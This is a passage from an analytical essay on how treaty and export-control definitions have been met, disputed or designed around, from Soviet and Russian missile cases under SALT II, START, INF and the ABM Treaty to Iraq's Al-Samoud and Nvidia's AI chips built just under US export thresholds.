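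This uncertainty made the five percent rule unenforceable near the limit, but it could not have excused a real difference of 50 percent in throw-weight. Suppose the American estimate for the old missile is 100, with a possible error of ten percent in either direction, and the new missile measures exactly 108. The true change could be anything from a 2 percent decrease to a 20 percent increase, so no inspector could say whether the missile complied. If the new missile measures 150, the increase is at least 36 percent, which is well over the limit.

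Soviet secrecy made the comparison harder. During a test, a missile radios back measurements of its performance, known as telemetry, which foreign analysts can use to work out its weights. SALT II allowed both sides to encrypt telemetry unless this impeded verification, and the Soviet Union encrypted a great deal of it. *SALT Shakers* attributes this vague wording partly to American reluctance to reveal what US intelligence could detect. Even before large-scale encryption, the United States had needed two years of Soviet tests, from early 1973 to early 1975, to establish the SS-19's size and throw-weight.

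Moscow denied the charges but gave no figures. The Soviet news agency Tass insisted that no second new type existed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*. After Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger announced that the SS-25 was operational, a Foreign Ministry spokesman denied any deployment that breached SALT II, according to the same newspaper's *Soviet Spokesman Denies Violations of SALT II Pact*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984) found most of the administration's charges weak but still concluded that the Soviets were "obviously trying to exploit treaty loopholes and ambiguities" with the SS-25 and with encryption.

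The data Moscow declared for START I in 1991 indicate that the SS-25 was very probably a second new type. They list a throw-weight of 600 kg for the SS-13 and 1,000 kg for the SS-25, which is two-thirds more. START had its own rules for measuring throw-weight, so the comparison with SALT II is not exact, but different rules are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

### A treaty that never entered into force

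The SS-25 may not have been a violation in the strict sense, because SALT II was never legally binding. The treaty required ratification, and Carter asked the Senate to set it aside after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Both governments still said they would observe it. In his report, Reagan therefore accused the Soviet Union of violating a "political commitment", but he described Soviet breaches of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which was in force, as violations of a legal obligation.

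This weakened the treaty's definitions, because a government that broke the five percent rule risked only that the other side would stop observing the limits too. The United States abandoned the limits in May 1986, five months after the treaty would have expired, and Reagan gave Soviet noncompliance as the main reason. It exceeded them on 28 November, when it deployed its 131st heavy bomber equipped with air-launched cruise missiles. The Soviet Union kept the SS-25 in service.

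### Backfire, the bomber left off the list

SALT II named the American B-52 and B-1 and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev types as heavy bombers. A future type would count if it could carry out a heavy bomber's mission as well as these could, and any type would count if it was equipped with cruise missiles of more than 600 km range. The Soviet Tu-22M, which NATO called Backfire, was already in service, was not named and did not carry such missiles, so it stayed outside the overall limit of 2,250 missile launchers and heavy bombers.

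Colonel Croker, in *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, traces how this happened. American agencies agreed that the aircraft was mainly for attacking Europe and shipping, but that it could just about reach the United States without refuelling, on a one-way flight at high altitude that ended in a third country. The CIA estimated a much shorter range than the Defense Intelligence Agency did. Backfire also had a probe for refuelling in the air, which would have extended its range. Washington at first kept refuelling out of the discussion because American bombers depended on it heavily.

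Officials in the Office of the Secretary of Defense described Backfire as either the world's best medium bomber or its worst heavy bomber. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to count it because it could reach the United States at all, while others wanted to classify it by how the Soviets intended to use it. Both positions were reasonable, and no measurement of the aircraft could have decided between them, so bargaining settled the question. The Soviet Union would have had to give up another weapon for each Backfire it counted, and it would have insisted on counting American aircraft based in Europe, which could reach Soviet territory. By the Carter years, most officials in Washington thought counting Backfire was not worth the concessions it would require.

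In January 1976 Kissinger offered to exempt the 120 Backfires already built and count all later ones. When Moscow refused, he proposed a limit of 275 until 1982, which also failed. Brezhnev had personally assured two American administrations that Backfire was not a heavy bomber, and he treated the issue as a matter of honour.

The solution was a Soviet statement outside the treaty, which Brezhnev handed to Carter in Vienna on 16 June 1979. In it, the Soviet Union promised not to give Backfire the ability to strike the United States, by in-flight refuelling or otherwise, and not to increase the bomber's production rate. Gromyko refused to state the rate, but Brezhnev intervened and confirmed that it would not exceed 30 a year. Carter replied that the United States considered these commitments essential to the treaty's obligations.

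The limit on Backfire production worked better than the promise about range. According to Reagan's report, Soviet factories built slightly more than 30 Backfires a year until 1984. The report also called the deployment of Backfires to Arctic bases inconsistent with the promise on range, but the Soviet statement did not mention bases. In August 1979 the White House had told the Senate that any significant upgrade in the bomber's range and payload would break the Soviet assurances. As with the American statement on heavy missiles in 1972, the Soviets answered that they would not be bound by a unilateral interpretation. In 1991 the two governments again dealt with Backfire through a Soviet declaration outside the treaty, this time START I.

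### What START I counted

START I, which the two countries signed in July 1991, limited warheads as well as launchers. Inspectors could not open every missile, so negotiators agreed to count every missile of a given type as carrying the same fixed number of warheads.

The two sides had disagreed about how to set the number of warheads counted for each missile type. According to a State Department memorandum of a meeting on 9 December 1987, the American delegation proposed writing a number into the treaty for each existing type and checking it by inspection. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, wanted to base the number on flight tests. He argued that a side which tested a missile with 12 or 14 warheads and declared 10 could quickly add the rest in a crisis. Admiral Jonathan Howe replied that the United States wanted to keep the right to modernise its missiles. The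 United States also had a practical interest in not counting by tests, since it had tested Minuteman III with seven warheads and deployed it with three.

START set the number of warheads credited to each existing missile type and forbade raising it. A government that wanted more warheads on a missile therefore needed one that counted as a new type, which would get its own number. The definition of a new type thus mattered as much as it had in SALT II, but for the opposite reason.

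| Feature | New type under SALT II | New type under START I |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stages | Any change | Any change |
| Propellant of any stage | Any change | Any change |
| Length | More than 5% | 10% or more, for the first stage or for the missile without its front section |
| Diameter | More than 5% | 5% or more, for the first stage |
| Launch-weight | More than 5% | 10% or more |
| Throw-weight | More than 5% | An increase of 21% or more, together with a change of 5% or more in the length of the first stage |

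START I's wider percentage tolerances were stricter for their purpose. SALT II allowed each side only one new type, so a designer gained by having a new missile count as an old one, and narrow tolerances made that difficult. START I allowed new types other than heavy ones, so a designer who wanted more warheads gained by having an old missile count as new. Wide tolerances made that difficult because the missile had to change a great deal to qualify. START I also replaced the 1979 heavy-missile line with numerical thresholds of more than 106,000 kg of launch-weight or 4,350 kg of throw-weight, which were in effect the SS-19's own weights.

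### Russia's RS-24

Russia first flight-tested the RS-24, also called Yars, in May 2007. It carried several warheads and closely resembled the Topol-M, a single-warhead missile that had entered service in the 1990s. START I credited the Topol-M with one warhead and banned raising the number for an existing type, so Russia could not lawfully test a Topol-M with more. Russia declared the RS-24 a new type, to which the ban did not apply. In the 1980s Moscow had made the opposite argument about another missile, claiming that it was an existing type despite its new technology.

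The case that the RS-24 was legal is that START I defined a new type by physical measurements, and crossing any one threshold was enough. The treaty allowed new types to carry up to ten warheads. If the RS-24's first stage was five percent wider than the Topol-M's, for example, the RS-24 was a new type however similar the two missiles were otherwise, and Russia could give it several warheads.

Critics in the United States replied that the RS-24 was a Topol-M with more warheads, exactly what the ban was meant to prevent. American intelligence later listed the two as versions of one missile, the SS-27 Mod 1 (Topol-M) and Mod 2 (RS-24). This gives the critics some support but does not settle the legal question, because intelligence analysts do not use START's thresholds to name missiles. The answer depends on a few measurements, mainly of the first stage and the launch-weight, and public estimates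 of these are too rough to show whether any difference exceeds ten percent.

Russia did not deploy the RS-24 until START I had expired in December 2009, so any breach would have been in the flight tests. New START, signed in 2010, listed the RS-24 as an existing type and counted the warheads actually on each deployed missile, so Russia no longer needed to call it new.

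## What happens when the limit is on range or speed instead of size?

The disputes over the SS-25 and the RS-24 were about lengths, diameters and weights, which a missile has even in the factory. Its range and speed also depend on how the owner loads and flies it. Governments have limited range and speed anyway, because countries worry about whether a missile can reach them.

### One missile, several ranges

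A short-range ballistic missile burns its fuel in the first minute or so and then coasts. The rocket equation gives its speed when the fuel runs out: v = I × g × ln(m₀/m₁), where I is the specific impulse, a measure of engine efficiency in seconds, g is 9.81 m/s², m₀ is the mass at launch and m₁ is the mass after the burn. On a flat Earth without air, a missile launched at 45 degrees then travels a distance of v²/g.

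The table applies this to a hypothetical missile with a dry mass of 800 kg, 1,395 kg of propellant and a specific impulse of 240 seconds. Air resistance and gravity during the climb would shorten a real missile's range, but its range would respond to payload in the same way.

| Payload | Mass at launch | Mass after the burn | Speed after the burn | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kg | 3,195 kg | 1,800 kg | 1,350 m/s | 186 km |
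| 500 kg | 2,695 kg | 1,300 kg | 1,716 m/s | 300 km |
| 250 kg | 2,445 kg | 1,050 kg | 1,989 m/s | 404 km |
| None | 2,195 kg | 800 kg | 2,376 m/s | 575 km |

The owner can also shorten the range without changing the payload. With 5 percent less propellant, the missile carries 500 kg only 280 km. In the 1980s, Iraq extended the range of its Soviet-made Scuds from 280 to 600 km by adding fuel and lightening the payload, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Missile Program Profile*.

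A flight beyond a limit proves that the missile can exceed it, but a shorter flight proves very little, because the owner may have loaded less fuel, shut the engine down early or chosen an inefficient path. A rule on range has to specify the payload, the fuel load and whether design or test results count, much as a rule on chips has to specify the number format used to measure performance.

### The 300 km guideline for exports

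The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a group of states that coordinate their export controls on missiles. Its guidelines are an informal standard, not a treaty, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The strictest rules apply to Category I, which includes any complete missile that can carry at least 500 kg to at least 300 km. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* describes a "strong presumption of denial" for these exports. Missiles that reach 300 km with a smaller payload belong to Category II, and governments judge those exports case by case. The regime does not control complete missiles outside both categories.

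The definitions in the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) block the easiest evasions. Range means the greatest distance the design allows with full tanks on the best trajectory, so an exporter can't lower the figure by limiting the guidance software or basing it on an inefficient flight path. Payload includes fuzes and removable supports as well as the explosive. The annex also tells governments to consider "the ability to trade off" range and payload.

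Even so, several export missiles have advertised ranges just under the limit. Russia advertises the Iskander-E, the export version of its Iskander ballistic missile, with a range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg. India and Russia long advertised a range of 290 km for their BrahMos cruise missile. After India joined the regime in 2016, the two countries tested a version that flew more than 400 km, which suggests that the earlier figure reflected export rules more than engineering limits.

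The invented missile shows how little capability such a design loses. Suppose a manufacturer builds it with tanks 5 percent smaller, so that it carries 500 kg only 280 km. On an honest calculation it falls outside Category I, because it can't carry 500 kg to 300 km. But it can still carry about 440 kg to 300 km, or 250 kg to about 380 km. On a strict reading, the 380 km range puts it in Category II, where the exporter can still approve the sale.

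This is building to the limit, and whether it is also definitional gaming depends on what the customer wants the missile for. The 500 kg figure was based on the expected weight of a simple nuclear warhead. A buyer that wants conventional warheads gets nearly everything a Category I missile would offer, while one with a crude, heavy nuclear design gets less. The exporting government applies the definitions to its own industry's products, so no inspector checks the classification.

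### Iraq's missile for 150 km

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 banned Iraqi ballistic missiles with a range above 150 km but let Iraq keep and develop shorter-range ones. A monitoring plan that the Security Council also approved in 1991 extended the ban to any delivery system that could exceed 150 km "regardless of payload". The UN sent inspectors, first from a commission called UNSCOM and later from its successor, UNMOVIC.

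UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* (2005) explains that the range limit was not enough by itself because a missile under development has no settled payload, fuel load or burn time, and its makers can change all three after the tests. The inspectors therefore added rules they could check more directly. These barred Iraq from building liquid-fuel missiles wider than 600 mm, converting parts of the SA-2, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile, for use against ground targets, or testing SA-2 engines modified to run longer.

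The diameter rule affected both fuel and warheads. For a missile of a given length, propellant capacity grows with the square of the diameter. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003), the nuclear warhead Iraq was designing before the war needed a diameter of 800 mm, and inspectors judged that it would not fit on a missile narrower than 600 mm. NTI reports that Iraqi technicians had planned to widen a 500 mm design to 750 mm because the missile was unstable in flight, but settled on 600 mm after the UN prohibition in 1994.

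Iraq never formally accepted these extra rules, but it built no missile system that broke them before the inspectors left in December 1998. By the time UNMOVIC arrived in late 2002, Iraq was producing the Al-Samoud 2, which was 760 mm wide and used the SA-2 engine. UNMOVIC's *The development of Iraq's missile capabilities* (2003) reports that Iraq had imported about 380 of these engines outside the UN's procedure for supervised imports. The wider body could hold 2.3 times as much propellant as the 500 mm version, and the Washington Institute cites an estimate that the missile could fly nearly twice as far.

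Iraq itself declared the test flights that broke the 150 km range limit. *UN Finds No Long-Range Iraqi Missiles* (Hanely, 2003) reported that 13 of 40 flights had exceeded it. The longest covered 183 km. According to Dawn's *Iraq may lose Al Samoud II* (2003), Iraq replied that the missiles on the long flights had no warheads or guidance systems, and that a fully loaded missile would stay within the limit. Aaron Karp, an American expert on missile proliferation, said Iraq had a point.

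Karp was right about the physics. In the table above, a missile that carries 500 kg to 300 km flies 575 km with no payload, so an Al-Samoud 2 that flew 183 km empty could plausibly have come down short of 150 km with a warhead. Under the resolution alone, which did not mention payload, Iraq would have had an arguable case that the missile was legal. But the monitoring plan ruled out that argument by banning any missile that could exceed 150 km, regardless of payload.

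Besides looking at the flights, UNMOVIC convened experts from China, France, Germany, Ukraine, Britain and the United States, and specialists from four countries simulated the missile's performance from data Iraq had declared. The panel agreed unanimously that both declared variants could exceed 150 km. UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, told Iraq to begin destroying the missiles by 1 March, along with their warheads, engines, launch mechanisms, software and design documents (Blix, 2003, *Text of Chief U.N. Inspector's Letter*). By 17 March, 72 missiles and 47 warheads had been destroyed, according to an IAEA (2003) update. The inspectors left the next day, as war approached. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003) lists 25 missiles as still intact, but notes that UN figures differ.

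The same limit was hard to apply to the Al-Fatah, a solid-fuel missile that Iraq rated at 144 km, because there wasn't enough data. *Iraqi Missiles Reported to Exceed U.N. Limits* (Aita, 2003) reports that the missile exceeded the limit in 8 of 33 tests, with a longest flight of 161 km. The panel asked for more information before deciding, but the war began before it reached a decision. At 500 mm, the Al-Fatah was also narrower than the limit for liquid-fuel missiles, so inspectors had no second rule to use against it.

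### The RS-26 and one flight of 5,800 km

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. It defined the range of a new type of ballistic missile as the greatest distance over which its owner had tested it, and the range of a cruise missile as the distance it could cover in its standard design mode before running out of fuel.

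Under the rule for ballistic missiles, the parties didn't have to argue about payload, but an owner could take a missile out of the treaty with one long flight. The RS-26, which appears to consist of the first two stages of the RS-24, failed in its first test in 2011. *RS-26 Rubezh*, an entry in the missile database of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that in May 2012 the missile flew 5,800 km with a single light warhead, 300 km over the 5,500 km line, and thereafter counted as an ICBM under New START. In October 2012 it flew about 2,000 km with a heavier payload, and all its later tests were also well short of 5,500 km.

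Critics saw the RS-26 as an intermediate-range missile that had made one long flight for legal reasons. A US legislative proposal, quoted by the research site Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2017), asked for a ruling on whether the missile fell under the INF Treaty, because Russia had tested it at banned ranges "in more than one warhead configuration". On this view, a missile with a different payload counts as a different missile under the treaty. Schneider (2014), in *Confirmation of Russian Violation and Circumvention of the INF Treaty*, argued more broadly that Russia had both broken the treaty and found ways around it. The National Institute for Public Policy reprinted the paper in January 2026.

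The treaty's wording favours Russia, since it refers to the maximum tested range and doesn't mention payload. The short flights also have an innocent explanation, because Russia regularly tests ICBMs on the same 2,000 km route from Kapustin Yar to Sary-Shagan. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2013) lists three flights there by Topol, an older ICBM, between 2010 and 2012. But Topol can fly more than 10,000 km, while the RS-26 had exceeded the treaty's range threshold by about 5 percent with a light warhead, and would probably have fallen short of it with its usual payload.

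The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia's Rubezh Ballistic Missile Disappears Off the Radar* reports that Russian experts answered critics by saying that every RS-26, as an ICBM, would take up part of Russia's allowance of strategic missiles. The INF Treaty's range limit ended at 5,500 km, where New START's coverage began, so a missile that left one treaty fell under the other, much as an 11,000-ton cruiser became a capital ship under the Washington treaty. While New START's limits held, using the RS-26 to threaten Europe would have left Russia with less room for other strategic missiles, and Russia reportedly shelved it in 2018.

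In November 2024 Russia struck the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with a new missile, the Oreshnik. The US Defense Department said its design was based on the RS-26, and President Putin called it a medium-range missile. The INF Treaty had ended five years earlier, so the strike broke no limit, but it supports the critics' view that the RS-26 was suited to medium-range use. New START expired on 5 February 2026. With both treaties gone, it no longer makes any legal difference whether a Russian missile's range is above or below 5,500 km.

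### The 9M729 at 480 km

The other Russian missile in dispute was the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile that NATO calls the SSC-8. The treaty's test was how far the missile could fly, and the two governments disagreed. The Hindu reported that a Russian general at a January 2019 briefing gave its maximum range as 480 km, 20 km below the banned range. The United States put it well over 500 km.

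In the American account, Russia made use of an exception in the treaty. The treaty let a cruise missile intended for ships or aircraft fly any distance from a fixed launcher on land, if the launcher was used only for testing. According to a November 2018 statement by the US Director of National Intelligence, quoted in CSIS's *9M729 (SSC-8)*, Russia first flew the missile well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile one.

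The long flights would have been lawful for a naval missile, and the short ones for a short-range army missile, but the treaty banned a single missile that could do both. If the American account is right, the flights together showed that the 9M729 was such a missile, and the test exception served as cover for the violation. The case depends on the same missile having made both sets of flights, which outsiders could not see for themselves. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019) is an attempt to narrow the possibilities using the treaty's list of declared test sites, but it relies on the American intelligence chief's remark that Russia had made both kinds of test at the same site.

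Russia said it had fired the 9M729 at its maximum range on 18 September 2017 and that the missile had covered less than 480 km, according to TASS, the state news agency. It also put the system on display in January 2019, but The War Zone's *Russia Shows Off Parts of Its Controversial Cruise Missile System* (2019) noted that visitors saw only launch canisters and not the missile inside. Neither the test nor the display could establish how far the missile could fly, because a short flight does not reveal how much fuel it can hold, and a closed canister reveals even less. The War Zone also found it odd that Russia would build a longer missile with a larger launcher but a shorter range than the missile it was developed from. A heavier warhead might explain the shorter range, but it would hardly explain a larger launcher for so small a change.

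Inspectors could have measured the fuel tanks and run the engine to see how fast it burned fuel, but the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. The United States published no flight data, presumably to protect its sources. It suspended its obligations on 2 February 2019 and left the treaty that August. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials told Reuters that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine since August, and that one of the missiles had flown more than 1,200 km. Ukraine has an interest in making this claim, but a missile that lands 1,200 km from its launcher is better evidence than the United States or Russia offered in 2019, and makes the Russian figure very hard to believe.

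### Radar power and interceptor speed

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles. Its negotiators paid particular attention to radars, which take years to build and are hard to hide. In an agreed statement, they limited phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, to a "potential" of three million, calculated by multiplying the mean emitted power in watts by the antenna area in square metres.

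A radar with 100 m² of antenna and 30 kW of power exactly reaches the limit of 3 million watt-square metres, and so does one with 300 m² and 10 kW. Power and area are close substitutes when a radar searches the sky, so a cap on either one alone would have invited designers to increase the other. Capping their product removes that incentive. The distance at which a searching radar can detect an object grows only with the fourth root of this product, so doubling the distance would take sixteen times the permitted maximum. The formula did not count improvements in receivers or signal processing.

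Satellites could photograph the antenna, but analysts had to estimate its power from the signals. The harder problem was an exception for radars that tracked objects in space or helped to verify treaties. In 1983 American satellites found a huge phased-array radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, and this one stood far inland and faced across Soviet territory. Soviet officials said it was for tracking space objects. Photographs could not disprove this, though the radar's position made little sense for that job. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty, and the Soviet government agreed to dismantle it.

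The treaty was much vaguer about interceptors. It forbade the parties to give other defensive missiles the capability to counter strategic missiles, or to test them "in an ABM mode", without a number for either. This began to matter in the 1990s, when the United States developed defences against shorter-range missiles such as the Scud. In September 1997 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed two agreed statements that drew lines by speed:

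- A system whose interceptor flew no faster than 3 km/s complied, as long as nobody tested it against a target faster than 5 km/s or with a range above 3,500 km.
- A faster interceptor faced the same limits on its targets, and the parties could not base it in space. Whether it otherwise complied was left to each party's own judgement, subject to consultation.

The two target limits are nearly equivalent. Ignoring air resistance, a missile on the most efficient path over a round Earth reaches the ground at about 5.2 km/s if its range is 3,500 km, and at about 7.2 km/s if its range is 10,000 km. THAAD, the American army's planned interceptor, was below the 3 km/s line, and a faster naval system was above it. As with the Hawkins-class cruiser and the SS-19, a weapon one side already wanted helped determine the limit.

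For interceptors faster than 3 km/s, the agreement relied largely on statements of intent. The parties told each other that they had no plans for land-based or air-based interceptors faster than 5.5 km/s, or sea-based ones faster than 4.5 km/s, but governments can change their plans.

The limits on targets were easier to observe, but they restricted what a party could prove about its interceptor more than what the interceptor could do. They were still a restraint, because a general would hesitate to rely on a defence that nobody had tested against a fast warhead. The agreed statements never entered into force, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002. In November 2020 it used the SM-3 Block IIA, a naval interceptor designed against shorter-range missiles, to destroy a target that imitated an ICBM. The interceptor may have had at least some of that capability before anyone tested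 it.

### Lines that outsiders could check

The table sorts these limits by the evidence that another party could gather without the owner's help.

| Limit | What counted | Evidence available to others |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 600 mm | Width of the missile | Inspectors measured it |
| INF, 5,500 km, ballistic missiles | Longest test flight | Radars and satellites tracked the flights |
| ABM Treaty, radar potential of three million | Power times antenna area | Photographs showed the area; signals gave an estimate of the power |
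| 1997 statements, 5 km/s and 3,500 km | Speed and range of the target in tests | Partly visible from outside |
| Iraq, 150 km | Greatest range with any payload | Test records and simulations, both largely from Iraq's own data |
| INF, 500 km, cruise missiles | Distance until the fuel ran out | Secret intelligence, or the owner's figure |
| MTCR, 300 km and 500 kg | Greatest range and payload of the design | The exporter's own assessment |
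| 1997 statements, plans for faster interceptors | Intentions | A declaration |

A limit that others could check was not always a good one. Anyone with the right radar could confirm that the RS-26 had flown 5,800 km, but that distance was a poor guide to how Russia would use the missile. The 500 km limit on cruise missiles was much closer to what Europeans feared, but only two governments could apply it. Iraq's diameter rule did better on both counts, because a wider missile held more fuel and an inspector could check the width with a tape measure, but it worked only while inspectors were in Iraq.

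## How have AI chips been designed to export-control thresholds?

Since October 2022 the United States has used numerical thresholds to decide which AI chips companies may sell to China. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI accelerators, has responded by designing several chips that fall just below them. The thresholds are set by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, and the US government can change them without China's agreement. But it still has to define an advanced chip in numbers, as the Washington conference had to define a capital ship, and chip designers study the definition as closely as naval architects did.

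### What BIS counts

Most of the arithmetic in AI models is multiply-accumulates, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is twice its peak rate of multiply-accumulates, in trillions per second, times the bit length of the operation (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). The rate is doubled because the industry usually counts a multiply-accumulate as two operations.

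Nvidia's H100, the main chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024, performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. On 8-bit numbers it performs about 1,979 trillion, which gives a TPP of 15,832. The small difference comes from rounding in Nvidia's published speeds. Because the formula multiplies speed by bit length, a firm can't lower a chip's TPP by quoting its speed for a different number format.

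Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's applicable silicon area in square millimetres. Only silicon with the three-dimensional transistors made in advanced factories counts, so a designer can't lower the figure by adding cheap, older silicon. The H100's applicable area is 814 mm², which gives a density of 19.4. The H20, which Nvidia later made for China, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second on the same area, giving it a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9.

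TPP and density both leave out memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can read data from its own memory) and the speed of the chip's links to other chips.

### The link that Nvidia cut

The October 2022 rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, covered a chip only if its processing speed times bit length, an early form of TPP, was at least 4,800 and its links to other chips could carry at least 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s). Connections to memory didn't count toward the 600 GB/s.

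BIS seems to have set both thresholds around the A100, the H100's predecessor, which had a TPP of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 GB/s. The controls applied only to chips that met both thresholds, so a designer could avoid them by falling short on whichever was easier to give up. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links cut to 400 GB/s and its TPP unchanged. In 2023 it did the same with the H100, whose links ran at 900 GB/s, and sold the result as the H800.

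The cut in link speed did slow training, because thousands of chips work on one model and must keep exchanging results. Suppose, with invented figures, that an H100 spends 80 milliseconds of each training step on arithmetic and 20 waiting for the links. On an H800 the waiting rises to 45 milliseconds and the step from 100 to 125, so a buyer needs about a quarter more chips for the same work. Engineers can reduce this penalty by overlapping arithmetic and communication. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers described arranging the work so that less data had to cross the slow links. The A800 and H800 were a fairly pure case of definitional gaming, since they were lawful and gave buyers most of what the rule was meant to withhold.

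### A limit on density

A year later BIS dropped the link test. Its revised rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), took effect on 17 November 2023 and covered any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, including the A800 and the H800. It also added a test for performance density, to stop buyers from getting the same computing power by combining smaller chips. If a firm divided the H100 into four chips, each would have a TPP of 3,956, under the 4,800 threshold. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4 and the rule would cover it.

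| TPP of a data-centre chip | Density at which the 2023 rule covers it |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 or more |
| Under 1,600 | None |

Within weeks, reports described three new data-centre chips that Nvidia had prepared for China, the H20, L20 and L2. Nvidia also made the RTX 4090D, a version of its best gaming card. Each chip's reported specifications fall just under a different threshold.

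| Chip | TPP | Silicon area | Density | Nearest line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 mm² | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 (1.3% under) |
| L20 | 1,912 | 609 mm² | 3.14 | Density of 3.2 (2% under) |
| L2 | 1,544 | about 294 mm² | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 (3.5% under) |
| RTX 4090D | 4,707 | 609 mm² | 7.7 | TPP of 4,800 (1.9% under) |

The H20 had to satisfy two limits at once. A chip with a TPP just below 2,400 needs more than 750 mm² of silicon to keep its density under 3.2. The H100's silicon was slightly larger than that, so Nvidia could use the same silicon for the H20 with most of its arithmetic units switched off. Each H20 used as much factory capacity as an H100 but did only 15 percent as much arithmetic. The density test raised the cost of supplying China but did not restrict the memory Nvidia attached to the chip.

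The RTX 4090D depended on an exemption for chips not "designed or marketed" for data centres, which BIS applied only to chips with a TPP below 4,800. The ordinary RTX 4090 scored about 5,285 and lost its place in the Chinese market, so Nvidia made the 4090D by switching off about a ninth of the processing cores. With a density of 7.7, the 4090D would have been in the strictest class if it had been a data-centre chip. Like "sole object" in the Hague Declaration, "designed or marketed" depends on the maker's intent and doesn't restrict what buyers do afterwards. Chinese workshops reportedly rebuilt gaming cards to fit into servers.

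### What the H20 kept

Training a model and running it for users put different demands on a chip. A language model writes its answer in tokens, short pieces of text, and the chip has to read essentially the whole model from memory for each one. The arithmetic is quick by comparison, so the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory.

Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed but gave it more and faster memory than the original H100 had. The table compares the two chips on a hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), stored at 8 bits each. It assumes one user per chip and theoretical peak speeds, which no real system achieves.

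| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,824 | 2,368 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| Link speed | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Time to read a 1,000-token question | 0.07 s | 0.47 s |
| Time to write a 500-token answer | 10.4 s | 8.8 s |
| Total | 10.5 s | 9.2 s |

The H100 is almost seven times as fast as the H20 at reading the question, which depends on arithmetic because the chip can process all the question's tokens together. But the H20 is faster at writing the answer, which depends on memory.

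The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has claimed that the H20 runs models about 20 percent faster than the H100. That is almost exactly the ratio of their memory bandwidths, 4.0 to 3.35, so the claim holds when memory bandwidth is the bottleneck, which is not always the case. In the example, the H100 finishes first once the question is more than about eight times as long as the answer. Operators also serve many users at once, which favors the H100 because a chip reads the model from memory once for all of them, while the arithmetic grows with each user. On the same assumptions, the H100 pulls ahead at about 44 simultaneous users.

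That crossover is probably too favourable to the H100, because each conversation also takes up memory. After loading this model, an H100 has 10 GB left for conversations and an H20 has 26 GB, so one H20 can hold more of them. The H20 also has an advantage with models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The claim of 20 percent seems right for a common kind of work but too generous as a general comparison, and the H20 was far weaker for training. The 2023 rule limited arithmetic, and the H100 already had more of that than it needed to run models.

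### The H20 licence and the H200

In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around the line to enable Chinese AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". In December 2024 BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) tightened the controls and restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory used in AI chips, on its own. But memory packaged with a permitted processor was exempt, so China could still import it inside Nvidia's H20. The government did not restrict the H20 until April 2025, sixteen months after Raimondo's warning.

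On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also applied to any chip that matched the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Earlier controls had let the H20 keep this bandwidth. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. By August, Reuters was reporting on a new Nvidia chip for China, the RTX 6000D, with a memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s, just under the new threshold of 1,400 GB/s.

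The Trump administration had reversed course on the H20 by then. In July 2025 Nvidia said that officials had promised to grant licences, and in August the company agreed to hand over 15 percent of the revenue. But Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia on 31 July over alleged security risks in the H20, and they then discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter ending in April 2025 and about $50 million in the quarter ending in October.

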